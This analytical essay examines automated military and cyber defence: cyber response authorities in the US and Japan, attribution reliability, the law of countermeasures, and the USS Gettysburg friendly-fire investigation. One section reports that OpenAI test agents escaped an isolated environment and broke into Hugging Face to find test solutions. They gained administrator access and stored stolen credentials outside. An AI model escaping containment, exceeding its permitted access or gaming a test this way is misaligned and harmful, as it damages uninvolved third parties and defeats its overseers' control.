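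Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using combat simulations to answer political questions about deterrence and escalation control, because those questions require different information. Lin-Greenberg avoids some of this problem by using his games to test one question and holding the rest of the scenario constant. But his teams faced a script instead of a live opponent, so he could observe the first retaliation but not any further escalation that might follow. The stakes are also unreal and time is compressed, which may make players bolder than they would be in office. Wargames can show that a sequence of moves is plausible and how people argue for each one, but not how likely that sequence is in a real crisis.

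### What if a government blames the machine?

A government that would once have blamed a mistaken engagement on a rash junior officer may soon blame its software instead. This might calm the other side, since software has no hostile intent and nobody has to prosecute a general. It might equally alarm them, because every other battery presumably runs the same software.

The most useful experiment seems not to have been done. It would tell officials or members of the public that a foreign state had killed some of their soldiers, randomly attribute the attack to an order, a junior officer's error or an automated error, and ask how they wanted to respond. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied how work was divided between human and machine in three surveys of Americans. But they measured support for the use of force, trust in the systems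 and how much people blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. Whether Americans blame their own operator is not direct evidence of whether the country that was hit would retaliate.

Any such excuse also has to be believable and arrive in time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about the systems they deploy. A government could then explain in advance how its batteries decide, and its opponent could check a later apology against that explanation. Engineers would still need to find out what the battery had done, ideally before the other side sent aircraft in response. In 1962 Moscow took a day to rebuke its own generals, and during that day Kennedy believed that Khrushchev might have ordered the shot.

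## What may a cyber defence do without asking, and who permits it?

An air defence battery can usually respond to an attack only by firing a missile, and nobody can undo a hit. Network defenders have many more options, from ignoring a message to breaking into a server in another country and deleting a program on it. How much of this they let software do by itself depends more on whose computer the response changes than on how fast the attack is.

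### Five responses

The table sorts the main responses by where their effects fall. The times are rough orders of magnitude.

| Response | Whose system it changes | Typical trigger | How fast it must be | Can the defender undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | The defender's own boundary | A listed address, a known attack pattern, too many failed log-ins | Under a second | Yes, by lifting the block |
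| Isolate a machine | The defender's own computer | Behaviour such as mass changes to files | Seconds to minutes | Usually, but not the work it interrupted |
| Redirect an intruder to a decoy | The defender's own network | Someone opens a file or server that no employee uses | Seconds to minutes | Mostly, though the intruder may notice |
| Act on a third party's server | A computer that the attacker has hijacked | Evidence that it is sending or directing an attack | Minutes to days | Only partly, and often only with the owner's help |
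| Disrupt the attacker's system | The attacker's own computer | A finding about who is behind the attack | Usually hours to weeks | Often not |

In cyber defence, defenders can undo most of the responses that must be fast. A firewall has to block a malicious message at once because the message can do its damage on arrival, but lifting a mistaken block takes a few seconds. Disrupting an attacker's system can usually wait, and the damage from a mistake may be permanent. In air defence, the decision to fire at an incoming missile must be made in seconds and cannot be reversed, so it is much harder to entrust to a rule.

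### One intrusion at an electricity company

Suppose somebody trying to break into an electricity company's systems makes 300 failed log-in attempts in a minute from one outside address, at ten past two in the morning. The firewall blocks traffic from that address without needing approval from staff, who are asleep. If the address belongs to a hotel, an engineer staying there can't log in either until someone lifts the block.

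The intruder comes back from another address with a stolen password, so the firewall lets the connection through. At 2:20 an employee's laptop starts contacting every server in the building, and a monitoring program isolates it. The head of security approved this response for laptops months ago. She excluded the computers that control substations because isolating one by mistake could itself cause a blackout. For those computers, the program has to wake an analyst.

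By 2:25 the intruder is active on a second machine. This time the program steers him to a decoy, a server full of fake substation diagrams, and the analyst watches what he does there. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025) lists decoys among the tactics of active defence, along with feeding attackers false data, diverting their malware's traffic to servers the defender controls, and putting digital watermarks in files to track the files remotely. A watermark that reports its location is an awkward case because the company puts it in its own file, but it works on the thief's computer.

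At 2:40 the analyst sees that the intruder's commands come from a server belonging to a small printing firm abroad. The firm is probably a victim too. *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について*, the Cabinet Secretariat's (2025) explanation of Japan's new cyber law, describes how attackers hide behind several layers of hijacked machines. The analyst can block the server, or ring the firm and ask it to remove the intruder's program. But she may not log in and remove it herself, even if she could do it in ten seconds.

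Prior authorisation ordinarily covers only the company's own computers. The head of security can write rules for those because the company owns them, but she can't give permission for the printers' server, however good her evidence. An American presidential directive of 2012, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, similarly defines "network defense" as protective work on a system "by the owner or with the consent of the owner", and excludes any unauthorised access to other computers. If the printers agree to let the analyst in, her work counts as defence.

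The company can usually defend itself within this limit. A port can't move out of a missile's path, but a company can refuse traffic or unplug a machine, so it rarely has to act on the attacker's machines in the first few seconds. A flood is harder to stop, because thousands of hijacked machines may fill the company's connection with traffic before the firewall can sort it. Even then, the company's internet provider can often discard the traffic before it reaches that connection. Acting on the sending machines is more useful when they keep attacking or are about to attack many victims at once. That decision usually falls to a government, which often has hours to make it.

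### The American rules of 2012

President Barack Obama's directive, PPD-20, was top secret, though its text later leaked. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Presidential Policy Directive 20* (2013) acknowledged that the directive existed and said officials could not discuss all of it.

Beyond network defence, PPD-20 distinguished operations by their purpose. *Defensive cyber effects operations* manipulated, disrupted or destroyed something outside the government's own networks to stop an imminent threat or an attack in progress. Operations with other aims, apart from intelligence collection, counted as offensive. Officials were to use defensive operations only if network defence or the police could not deal with the threat in time, or if a senior review found that an operation had advantages over the alternatives. They were to choose the least intrusive method feasible, and they normally needed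 the consent of any country where they expected effects, with exceptions for self-defence and for military action the President had approved.

The President had to approve any operation that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included loss of life, significant damage to property, serious harm to foreign policy or the economy, and significant retaliation against the United States. An official therefore had to predict how the other side would respond to know whether to ask the President. The President also had to approve operations with effects inside the United States.

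If there was no time to ask, the Secretary of Defense, or another department head with the right powers, could order an *Emergency Cyber Action*. He first had to determine that:

- the action was necessary in self-defence, to prevent imminent loss of life or significant damage with lasting national impact;
- network defence and law enforcement would be insufficient or too late;
- the action was unlikely to have significant consequences;
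- it was meant to be non-lethal, and no larger, wider or longer than the threat required.

The defence secretary had to coordinate with other departments where practicable and report to the President as soon as feasible. These conditions resemble Eisenhower's for wider emergencies, but the limit on the response was far tighter, because the secretary could not take even an emergency cyber action if he expected serious consequences.

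A department head, not a night-shift analyst or a computer, had to make the determinations for each particular attack. If the intruder at the electricity company became a national emergency at 2:40, officials might brief the Secretary and get a decision within an hour, which would be soon enough for an attack that spreads overnight but too late for one that does its damage in a second.

PPD-20 also allowed some actions on other people's computers to be authorised in advance. Departments were to draft criteria and procedures for responding to "persistent malicious cyber activity", which the President would approve. Responses had to use the minimum action required and be unlikely to have significant consequences. The directive didn't explicitly require a person to examine each case or permit a machine to respond without one. It also required the Pentagon to plan tests of countermeasures that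 would affect outside computers without breaking into them. So in 2012 American officials were at least preparing to respond outside their own networks under rules set in advance.

### What has replaced PPD-20

President Donald Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). According to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, NSPM-13 let the Pentagon and its Cyber Command start operations without prior White House approval. WorkScoop quotes Grant Schneider, then the federal information security officer, as saying it "gives more authority to the people who need to actually make those decisions". A senior official called the new policy much quicker than the old one and credited it with "operational success", though he was praising his own administration's work.

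The memorandum is classified, so outsiders can't tell how far down the chain of command this authority goes, or whether a commander can authorise a whole class of automated responses. The Biden administration reviewed it. The new policy speeds up human approval, but that doesn't show that it lets software act abroad.

Publicly known changes since then mostly concern other problems. In June 2025 Trump signed an executive order on protecting American systems against foreign threats. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026) describes a memorandum of 12 June 2026 that sets rules for the government's own military and intelligence networks. (The numbering restarted with Trump's second term.) *Trump memo expands NSA role in cyber defence* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can issue emergency directives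 for these networks. These directives may have to be fast, but they apply to systems the government owns.

Another memorandum, signed on 12 August 2026, covers operations outside the government's networks. According to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), vetted American companies will be able to conduct surveillance and "cyber effects operations" against foreign criminal groups. SiliconANGLE's *Trump memo lets vetted US firms run offensive cyber operations abroad* (2026) reports that these effects include disrupting or destroying a target's systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) says companies may propose operations and officials from the Justice Department and Homeland Security will run the programme.

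A company needs the government's express written approval before an effects operation, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. It therefore cannot decide on its own to "hack back", which means breaking into an attacker's computer in retaliation. The electricity company's analyst still could not enter the printers' server that night. If her employer were in the programme, it could propose an operation against the gang behind the intrusion, and officials would decide later. The memorandum has a classified annex, which may contain exceptions, but its published terms suit planned disruption of known criminals much better than a response to an attack in progress.

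### Japan asks a commission first

Japan's rules are more informative because parliament passed them as public law in May 2025. The government's bill (2025) lets a specially designated police officer act when he finds traffic or files used, or suspected of being used, in a cyberattack and there is an urgent need to prevent serious harm to people or property. He can order whoever runs the computer to deal with the problem, or he can do so directly over the network.

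The Cabinet Secretariat describes three steps. The officer first gets into the attacking server, for example through a weakness in its software, then checks which programs are installed and running. Finally, the officer neutralises the server by stopping or deleting the attack program, or by changing the settings to lock the attacker out. *政府が「攻撃元サーバ」に踏み込む* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, stresses that neutralising the server does not mean destroying it.

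The officer needs prior approval from an independent commission, whose chair and four other members are appointed by the prime minister with the consent of both houses of parliament. He may act without approval when there is no time to ask, such as when a server is already sending traffic that could seriously disrupt an important computer. He must then promptly notify the commission, which checks whether he acted properly and, if necessary, recommends that his superiors make changes. He must also promptly tell whoever runs the server, unless that would hinder the response or he can't find them.

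If there is no good reason to think the server is in Japan, only officers of the National Police Agency may act, and they must consult the foreign minister first. The urgent exception waives the commission's approval but not this consultation. The consultation requirement will matter in most cases, because 99.4% of the attack-related traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses. So a program that automatically entered foreign servers would not satisfy the law. The foreign ministry could agree in advance how to handle certain attacks, which might cut the consultation to a quick phone call, but the published rules don't describe such an arrangement.

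For attacks that appear to have a foreign government behind them, the prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to act jointly with the police. The order must specify the attacks, the computers to protect, the kind of measures and how long it lasts. Even with this prior political authorisation, the soldiers still need the commission's approval for a particular measure, with the same exception, and they must consult the foreign minister about servers abroad.

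The neutralisation powers came into force on 1 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. The article names Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court, as the commission's head. Jiji Press, a Japanese news agency, also reported that police and military operations began that day. @IT gives the October start only for the military, with the police powers expected by November. The programme to collect and analyse communications, meant to help find hostile servers, starts only in autumn 2027. Until then, officials must rely on other sources, such as infrastructure companies and foreign governments.

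Japan may soon widen the law. After a series of data breaches, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered ministers on 6 November to consider revising it, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches*. Three days later, Jiji Press wrote that the main proposal was to monitor traffic within Japan as well as traffic crossing its borders. Neither report mentions any use of the power to neutralise a server. The commission must tell parliament how many approvals it gives and how many notices it receives after urgent actions, so the public should eventually learn whether the exception for urgent cases has become the usual practice.

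Canada decides more in advance than Japan does. Under its Communications Security Establishment Act of 2019, the defence minister, after consulting the foreign minister, can authorise defensive cyber operations abroad for up to a year. The agency can then act sooner than under the Japanese approach, which requires more decisions about individual servers, but it must stay within limits that a minister has already accepted.

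### MonsterMind

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who had leaked many of the agency's secrets, told *Wired* magazine about a programme called MonsterMind, which would look for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign cyberattack and block the attack from entering the country. According to the *Wired* passage quoted in Schneier's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014), similar programmes had existed for decades, but MonsterMind's ability to "automatically fire back, with no human involvement" was new.

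If it worked that way, it would have combined two very different responses in one automatic sequence, blocking an attack at home and attacking someone else's computer. Snowden warned that the counterattack could hit an innocent party, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report details NSA plans for cyberwarfare tool*. The printers in the example would be such a party.

The public evidence for the programme is essentially his account. The Arkansas paper reports that MonsterMind was "in the works", and The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* also treats it as a plan. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the NSA finished it or switched it on, what "fire back" meant, or who would have authorised it. PPD-20 called for standing criteria and tests of countermeasures, which makes such a plan somewhat more plausible. But it also required minimum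 force and low expected consequences, which would be hard to guarantee for an automatic counterattack through hijacked machines.

### What governments acknowledge using

The public record twelve years later shows much less autonomy. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, looked for defensive AI systems that governments have deployed and disclosed. All the systems they found, including American threat-hunting tools and pilot projects, detected suspicious activity and alerted an analyst, who still had to authorise each action.

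The October 2026 paper does not describe its search method, and a secret counterattack programme would not appear among disclosed systems anyway. The paper also defines an autonomous system narrowly, as one that selects its own targets and chooses its own actions within limits set by a state. A firewall that blocks every address on a list does neither, so the paper's finding is compatible with the *Wired* report that automatic blocking is decades old. The finding suggests that governments do not admit to letting AI choose among responses, though they may still use other automated defences.

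Nayak and colleagues found no real example, so they invented one. Their system could not disrupt or destroy anything outside the state's own networks. It kept a log for legislators to review every 30 days, and operators could stop it at any time. The researchers scored it 0.91 out of 1 on five measures of human control, with the ability to override it counting for 30% of the total. The pass mark was 0.875 for a target with an 85% chance of being civilian.

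Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are fragile. The weights and the pass mark are illustrative, and three instances of a language model independently scored the same system at 0.80 to 0.82, a fail. A more basic problem is that fast defences often leave no time for an override. Without one, the imaginary system's score would drop from 0.91 to about 0.63. Nayak and colleagues suggest that defensive systems might need a separate standard, with more weight on predictable behaviour and later audit. That seems reasonable for blocking traffic or isolating a laptop, where a mistake is usually easy to undo, but much less reasonable for acting on the printers' server.

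Official research programmes have gone further in contests. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest on a purpose-built network in which seven computer systems, without human help, found and patched flaws in their own software and attacked one another's. Defence researchers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States have since run a series of simulated contests called CAGE, in which software agents defend a network by choosing among actions such as removing malware, restoring a machine from a clean copy or setting up a decoy. All of those actions change the defender's own computers. A good score in a simulation is little evidence of how an agent would perform in a working hospital or power station, where restoring the wrong machine can stop something people need.

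## Why is it harder to set a safe threshold for acting on someone else's network?

A missile on a radar screen has its own position, speed and course. A crew that identifies it correctly can shoot it down without knowing who launched it, because the missile is the threat. Similarly, a firewall only has to recognise a malicious message to block it.

A defender who wants to disable the computer that sent the message has a harder problem. She needs *attribution*, the identification of the person, group or state behind a cyber operation. Intruders can borrow or copy most of the evidence for it. An internet address identifies a machine but not whoever controls it. Hacking tools leak, and other groups reuse them. Habits such as working hours, language and a favourite order of steps are harder to fake, but a patient intruder can imitate them, and an intruder using an AI system may leave no pattern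 of working hours to trace.

Radar data can mislead too, as the false missile track of April 2003 apparently did, but nobody was trying to aim the Patriot at a friendly pilot. A network intruder may well want the defender to hit somebody else. If he learns what triggers an automatic counterattack, he can choose its target, so publishing the threshold would help him, even though it might deter an air force.

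### Three steps, each 90% reliable

Suppose a rule lets software disrupt a server on behalf of a government once it has made three findings: the server is directing the attack, a particular hacking group controls the server, and that group works for a particular foreign state. If each finding is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

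or about 73% of the time. If a wrong engagement is three times as bad as a missed one, the software needs to be 75% sure, so three respectable findings narrowly fail. Each would have to be about 91% reliable to reach 75%, and about 98% to reach 95%. It's also hard to know whether the figure is 90% or 98%. Engineers can fly test aircraft past a radar, but analysts often never learn who was really behind an attack.

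Now suppose all three findings depend on one clue, such as a program that only this group seems to use, and that in one case out of ten an intruder has planted it. In those cases, all three findings are wrong.

| | Independent errors | One shared clue |
|---|---|---|
| All three findings right | 72.9% | 90% |
| One or two wrong | 27% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 10% |

The chain is right more often with the shared clue than with independent errors. But when errors are independent, a wrong finding usually sits beside a right one that may contradict it. If any contradiction stopped the software, only about one in 730 counteractions would hit the wrong party. With the shared clue, the findings never contradict each other, so the software always acts, and one counteraction in ten hits the wrong party. That rate will rise, because intruders who discover that the clue works will plant it more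 often.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face runs a website that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its models could break into computer systems, with many of the usual safeguards off (OpenAI, 2026). The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of steps without a person directing each one. They escaped from the isolated test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

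Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own network. It closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled stolen credentials and told the police. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know which model had powered the agents.

 It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked out of its safeguards or a freely downloadable one without any. It was neither.

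OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July.) Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate odd activity in its research systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies made the connection a week after the attack ended, because one had asked the other for help.

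If Hugging Face had used software that automatically struck back during those days, it would have found these targets:

| What the agents used | Whose it was | Likely result of disabling it |
|---|---|---|
| An application on the cloud service Modal, as a launchpad | A Modal customer | A setback for the agents and an outage for the customer |
| An online storage account | A user of another company, which OpenAI does not name | Loss of the agents' store, and perhaps of the user's files |
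| Public sites for sharing text or taking screenshots | Their operators | Disruption for ordinary users |
| A server that supplied software packages | OpenAI | Possibly an end to the attack |

Only the last target belonged to OpenAI, the company responsible. But the agents had broken into that server too, so a defender who saw OpenAI's name could not have told whether the company was the attacker or another victim, and in a sense it was both.

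Disabling the launchpad could also have destroyed evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs it retrieved from the launchpad, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Even with both companies cooperating, the facts took time to establish. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the companies' first accounts described materially different routes into the system.

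Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He is probably right, but the model's origin would have been poor evidence of who was responsible. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it, so anyone, including an intruder, can download and use it.

### What the law of countermeasures requires

A *countermeasure* is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's unlawful act, to make it stop and repair the harm. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility and their commentary. These rules apply to governments, so Hugging Face could not have relied on them itself.

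Attribution is the hardest condition for an automatic rule to meet. A state may direct countermeasures only at the state responsible, and it "acts at its peril" if it has misjudged whether that state broke the law. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024), a report by two Chinese and two European legal experts, also concludes that good faith is not enough. A government that relied on the 73% chain would therefore act unlawfully about one time in four, even if its software applied the rule perfectly. The standard of proof is unsettled, but international courts tend to look for "clear and convincing evidence", according to CCDCOE, a cyber defence research centre linked to NATO. In practice this means the claim must be substantially more likely than not, and lawyers could argue about whether 73% is enough.

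The third finding in the chain also involves a legal question. As Nayak and colleagues explain, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do, whether a person or a machine performs the act. It is responsible for a private company's attack only if it directed or controlled the attack, and the test for control is demanding. In Schneier's hypothetical case, the company's Chinese nationality would not make China responsible.

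Hijacked servers add a further difficulty because a valid countermeasure against one state does not excuse a breach of another state's rights. The printing firm's server in the earlier example would normally be off limits if it were in a third country. Chen and colleagues allow an exception if that country broke a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for such attacks. But governments disagree about whether this duty is binding in cyberspace. Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand have described it as voluntary, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*.

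A government also cannot use countermeasures to prevent an attack. A warship's crew may fire first if they see hostile intent, but a countermeasure must respond to an unlawful act that has already happened. A programmer could build this condition into a rule fairly easily, but the software would still have to distinguish an unlawful intrusion from, say, a badly configured machine.

A rule could meet part of the proportionality condition by limiting the response. It might let software interrupt a server's connection for an hour but not delete anything, which would also help meet the requirement to choose reversible measures where possible. But the response must be commensurate with the injury, and Hugging Face was still assessing its losses three days after the attack ended. The effect on the target also matters. An hour's interruption may be trivial for a server that stores old brochures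 but serious for one that a clinic relies on, and the software may be unable to distinguish the two.

Before acting, the injured state must call on the responsible state to stop and make reparation, give notice of its decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. In an urgent case it may skip the notice and the offer, but Chen and colleagues read the articles as still requiring the demand to stop. Britain goes further and denies that it must always give notice before responding to a covert intrusion, in a statement reproduced by CCDCOE. Software could send a demand to a foreign ministry in a second, but the Commission wants the other state to have some opportunity to respond, and a ministry needs longer than that. If the software waits an hour for an answer, a person has time to review the case too.

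International law may also limit automatic responses shared between allies. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) concludes that a state may not take countermeasures on a victim's behalf if it has suffered no injury itself, though it may help the victim take its own. On this view, allies could share warnings automatically, but an ally could not lawfully use software to take countermeasures for the victim.

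### Pleading necessity instead

A government that cannot establish who attacked it may still plead *necessity*. Under Article 25 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, it must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states it affects, and the government must not have contributed to the situation.

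This plea fits cases involving hijacked servers better, because the government need not prove that another state did anything wrong. But the "only way" test is strict. The plea fails if the defender could have blocked the traffic or disconnected the machine under attack, even if disconnecting it would have been expensive.

Officials could prepare most of the legal argument in advance and write a rule listing systems that are too dangerous to disconnect, such as the electricity company's substation computers. But they could not establish before the attack that no other remedy would work or that the foreign server did nothing essential, so someone would have to check both when the attack came.

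### Would a mistaken counteraction start a war?

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider's *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) reports a survey experiment that varied whether an attack on the United States used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. American respondents were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the attacks were comparable in magnitude.

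If foreign publics and leaders react in the same way, a mistaken counteraction on a network is less likely than a mistaken missile launch to lead to bombing, which lowers C_wrong. In 2019 the United States chose a cyberattack on Iran over an air strike, which fits this idea. But a survey of the public is only indirect evidence of how a government would respond if another country's software shut down one of its hospitals.

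Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied a more dangerous target, nuclear command systems, in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They ran a wargame in which 580 players, working in teams, handled a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. They varied whether a team had a secret way to attack the other side's nuclear command systems, and whether its own were vulnerable.

Fear of a cyberattack did not create an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The researchers were more worried by teams with secret access to the other side's systems, because overconfidence in that access encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the other side's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams had more reason to pre-delegate or automate their nuclear response. Doubts about communications had also pushed Eisenhower towards pre-delegation.

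The wargame suggests an important exception to the reassuring survey result. A server that looks ordinary from outside may support a nuclear command system, and software that disabled it could cause far more alarm than its designers intended. However, most network defence has nothing to do with nuclear command, and neither study tested an automatic counteraction that hit an innocent country.

### If the attack ends before anyone approves a reply

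Speed is the best argument for letting software act on outside machines. If one server were directing an attack on 500 organisations, and 20 of them lost their files every minute, the attack would be over in 25 minutes, before officials who need an hour could approve a response. Software that disabled the server after two minutes would save 460 organisations. An hour's outage for the server's innocent owner seems minor by comparison.

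The example assumes that the attack depends on one server. Malicious software that spreads by itself may not need one, and Hugging Face reported that its attackers' control system moved itself between public services. A counterattack might have targeted one uninvolved service after another while the agents continued the attack.

The software must also identify the right server within two minutes. If it can, it can also send the address to the other organisations, which can block it automatically at their own boundaries. This uses the same information and is nearly as fast, without breaking into a foreign machine. Outward action might still protect a few more organisations, because some will miss the warning or lack the equipment to act on it.

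Containment also changes the threshold for striking back. Suppose a missed attack is three times as bad as disabling an innocent server. With no other defence, the software need only be 25% sure before it acts. If containment prevents 90% of the damage, the remaining loss is only 0.3 times as bad as hitting the innocent server, and the threshold rises to

1 ÷ (1 + 0.3) = 0.77

so the 73% chain, which would easily have justified a counterattack before, no longer does.

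Containment has its own drawbacks, and it protects only the network that uses it. Hugging Face had removed OpenAI's agents from its systems by 16 July, but on 19 July they were still gaining access to more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI ended the tests the next day. It owned the machines, so it could do this without breaking into anything.

Defenders could get some of that speed by arranging consent in advance. A cloud company could agree to suspend a customer's machine within minutes of a credible report, keep its logs and restore it if the report was wrong. The customer would accept this in the contract, so the defender would not need to know which state, if any, was behind the attack. This would not help if a server's owner refused to cooperate, but the refusal would at least give officials a reason to look more closely at the owner.

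## What can review after the action correct?

After a wrong engagement, a review can stop further engagements, repair the harm, correct the threshold and supply evidence about responsibility. Some harm is easy to repair, as when a cloud company suspends the wrong customer's machine and switches it back on. Most of the harm from a missile hit can't be repaired, but a review can still do the other three things.

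| Job | After a missile launch | After a network block |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further engagements | Hold fire on the next track, and sometimes abort a missile in flight | Switch off the rule |
| Repair the harm | Rescue survivors, compensate families and tell them what happened | Lift the block, though the interrupted work may be lost |
| Correct the threshold | Possible, but from very few cases | Possible within a day, from many cases |
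| Supply evidence about responsibility | Possible if the ship or battery kept its records | Possible if the logs survive |

The first task of a review may have to be done within a minute or two of the action, even if the report comes out months later.

### The Gettysburg's two missiles

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier for cruise missiles and fired at both. The two men in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The other missile missed the second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

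WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025) reports that the shots came 92 seconds apart. At about the time of the first, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that had been labelled a cruise missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times (2025). The cruiser was close to firing at a third fighter when somebody on board yelled "abort", a review of a kind that came in time for that jet but too late for the second.

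The formal investigation took much longer. Central Command's first statement mentioned only the jet that the Gettysburg had shot down. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Navy leaders discussed lessons from the Red Sea in public in January 2025 but would not talk about the open investigation. The Navy removed the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, that month. Accounts by the aircrew also reached social media, and investigators learned that the crew were upset because nobody seemed to be acting to prevent a repeat. The Navy published the 152-page report, with many passages blacked out, on 4 December 2025, 347 days after the shots.

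The investigators blamed the captain most. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrote that he had "low situational awareness", which his team could not help him regain. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The watch was changing, and some sailors had been on duty for more than nine hours. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the mistake but did not speak up forcefully enough. The investigators also thought the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot, which is a demanding standard if he had only 92 seconds.

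The ship's IFF was also faulty, and the sailors on watch did not know it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites one account in which the identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser.

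Other failings were at command level. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, the Navy had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. Nobody from the Gettysburg had helped to plan that night's air strikes, although the ship ran air defence for the whole group.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. The software problem that affected IFF was found on ships across the fleet. One wrong engagement thus revealed a danger to many other crews, which is the best result a review can achieve. But the official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes without mentioning equipment: too little joint training, forceful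 backup and cohesion.

A correction can also fail to reach the people who need it. The carrier Truman hit a merchant ship in February 2025, and investigators compared the accident to two collisions in 2017 that killed 17 sailors, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). After the 2017 collisions, the Navy promised to deal with poor training and exhaustion. It tightened its rules on rest, but John Cordle, a retired captain who worked on them, told WVTF that they do not apply to carrier groups in the same way. The Navy now has an office responsible for getting such lessons into training.

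### What does a reviewer need?

To tell a bad rule from a bad decision, a reviewer needs the sensor data, the machine's recommendation, a timed record of what the humans did, and the threshold in force at the time, including any temporary orders. The investigators of the Iran Air shoot-down had most of this on the Vincennes's tapes, so they could show that the crew had misreported correct data. The public has no comparable record for the Patriot missile that killed Nathan White in 2003, and there are still three competing accounts of who fired it. Network logs should also record which version of a rule was active, because an analyst may have changed it before anyone reviews the incident.

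The reviewer should not belong to the command that fired. After one American unit fired on another in the 1991 Gulf War, the regiment responsible opened its own investigation within hours. GAO, Congress's audit office, later concluded that the Army had failed to gather evidence and had overlooked many documents. A senior Army lawyer believed that one investigating officer had started with his conclusion. GAO found no evidence of a cover-up, which suggests that an investigation can go wrong even when nobody means to hide the truth. The Army later revoked bravery awards connected with the incident and, according to GAO, reviewed 11 friendly-fire incidents from the war.

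The Gettysburg investigation was more independent than that. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw it, commanded a different strike group. But Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed it off, was partly judging himself. He wrote that as fleet commander he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the Truman's group, an admission that a less candid admiral might have left out.

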